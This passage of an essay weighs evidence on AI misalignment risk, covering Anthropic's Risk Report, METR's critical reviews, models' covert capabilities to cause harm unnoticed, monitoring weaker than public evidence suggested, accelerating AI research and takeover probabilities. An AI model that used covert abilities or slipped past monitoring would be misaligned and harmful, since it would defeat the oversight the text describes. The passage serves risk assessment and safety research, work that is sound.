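Developers can benefit from more capable AI researchers only if those researchers are safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment as of July. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Later claims concern how well aligned the models are and whether safeguards would limit the damage if they were misaligned. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, or might change suddenly as models grow.

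METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

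The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review is more credible because it was critical and still came through this process, though the reviewers could not check the company's evidence.

If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, each gain in covert ability reduces the safety margin. This supports the takeover researchers' objection to some capability-enhancing interventions, especially those that improve long-term planning or computer skills. It is also a problem for anyone who relies on AI to do safety research, because a model that can do that research well may be too capable to trust.

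The margin may also be shrinking faster than it used to. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research.

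If AI capabilities advance faster by default, a safety researcher who adds a useful ability to a model probably makes less difference, since a company would have added it soon anyway. Faster progress also makes it more urgent to do work that would otherwise come too late, such as developing better tests for covert abilities.

A company can also slow down by itself. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but would continue smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

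Even a delay that short could matter in the break-even model. Suppose a year's delay, if researchers used it well, would lower the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point, the top of Carlsmith's range. A delay of two and a half days would then lower it by about 1 in 15,000, more than 500 times the break-even figure for the medical chatbot.
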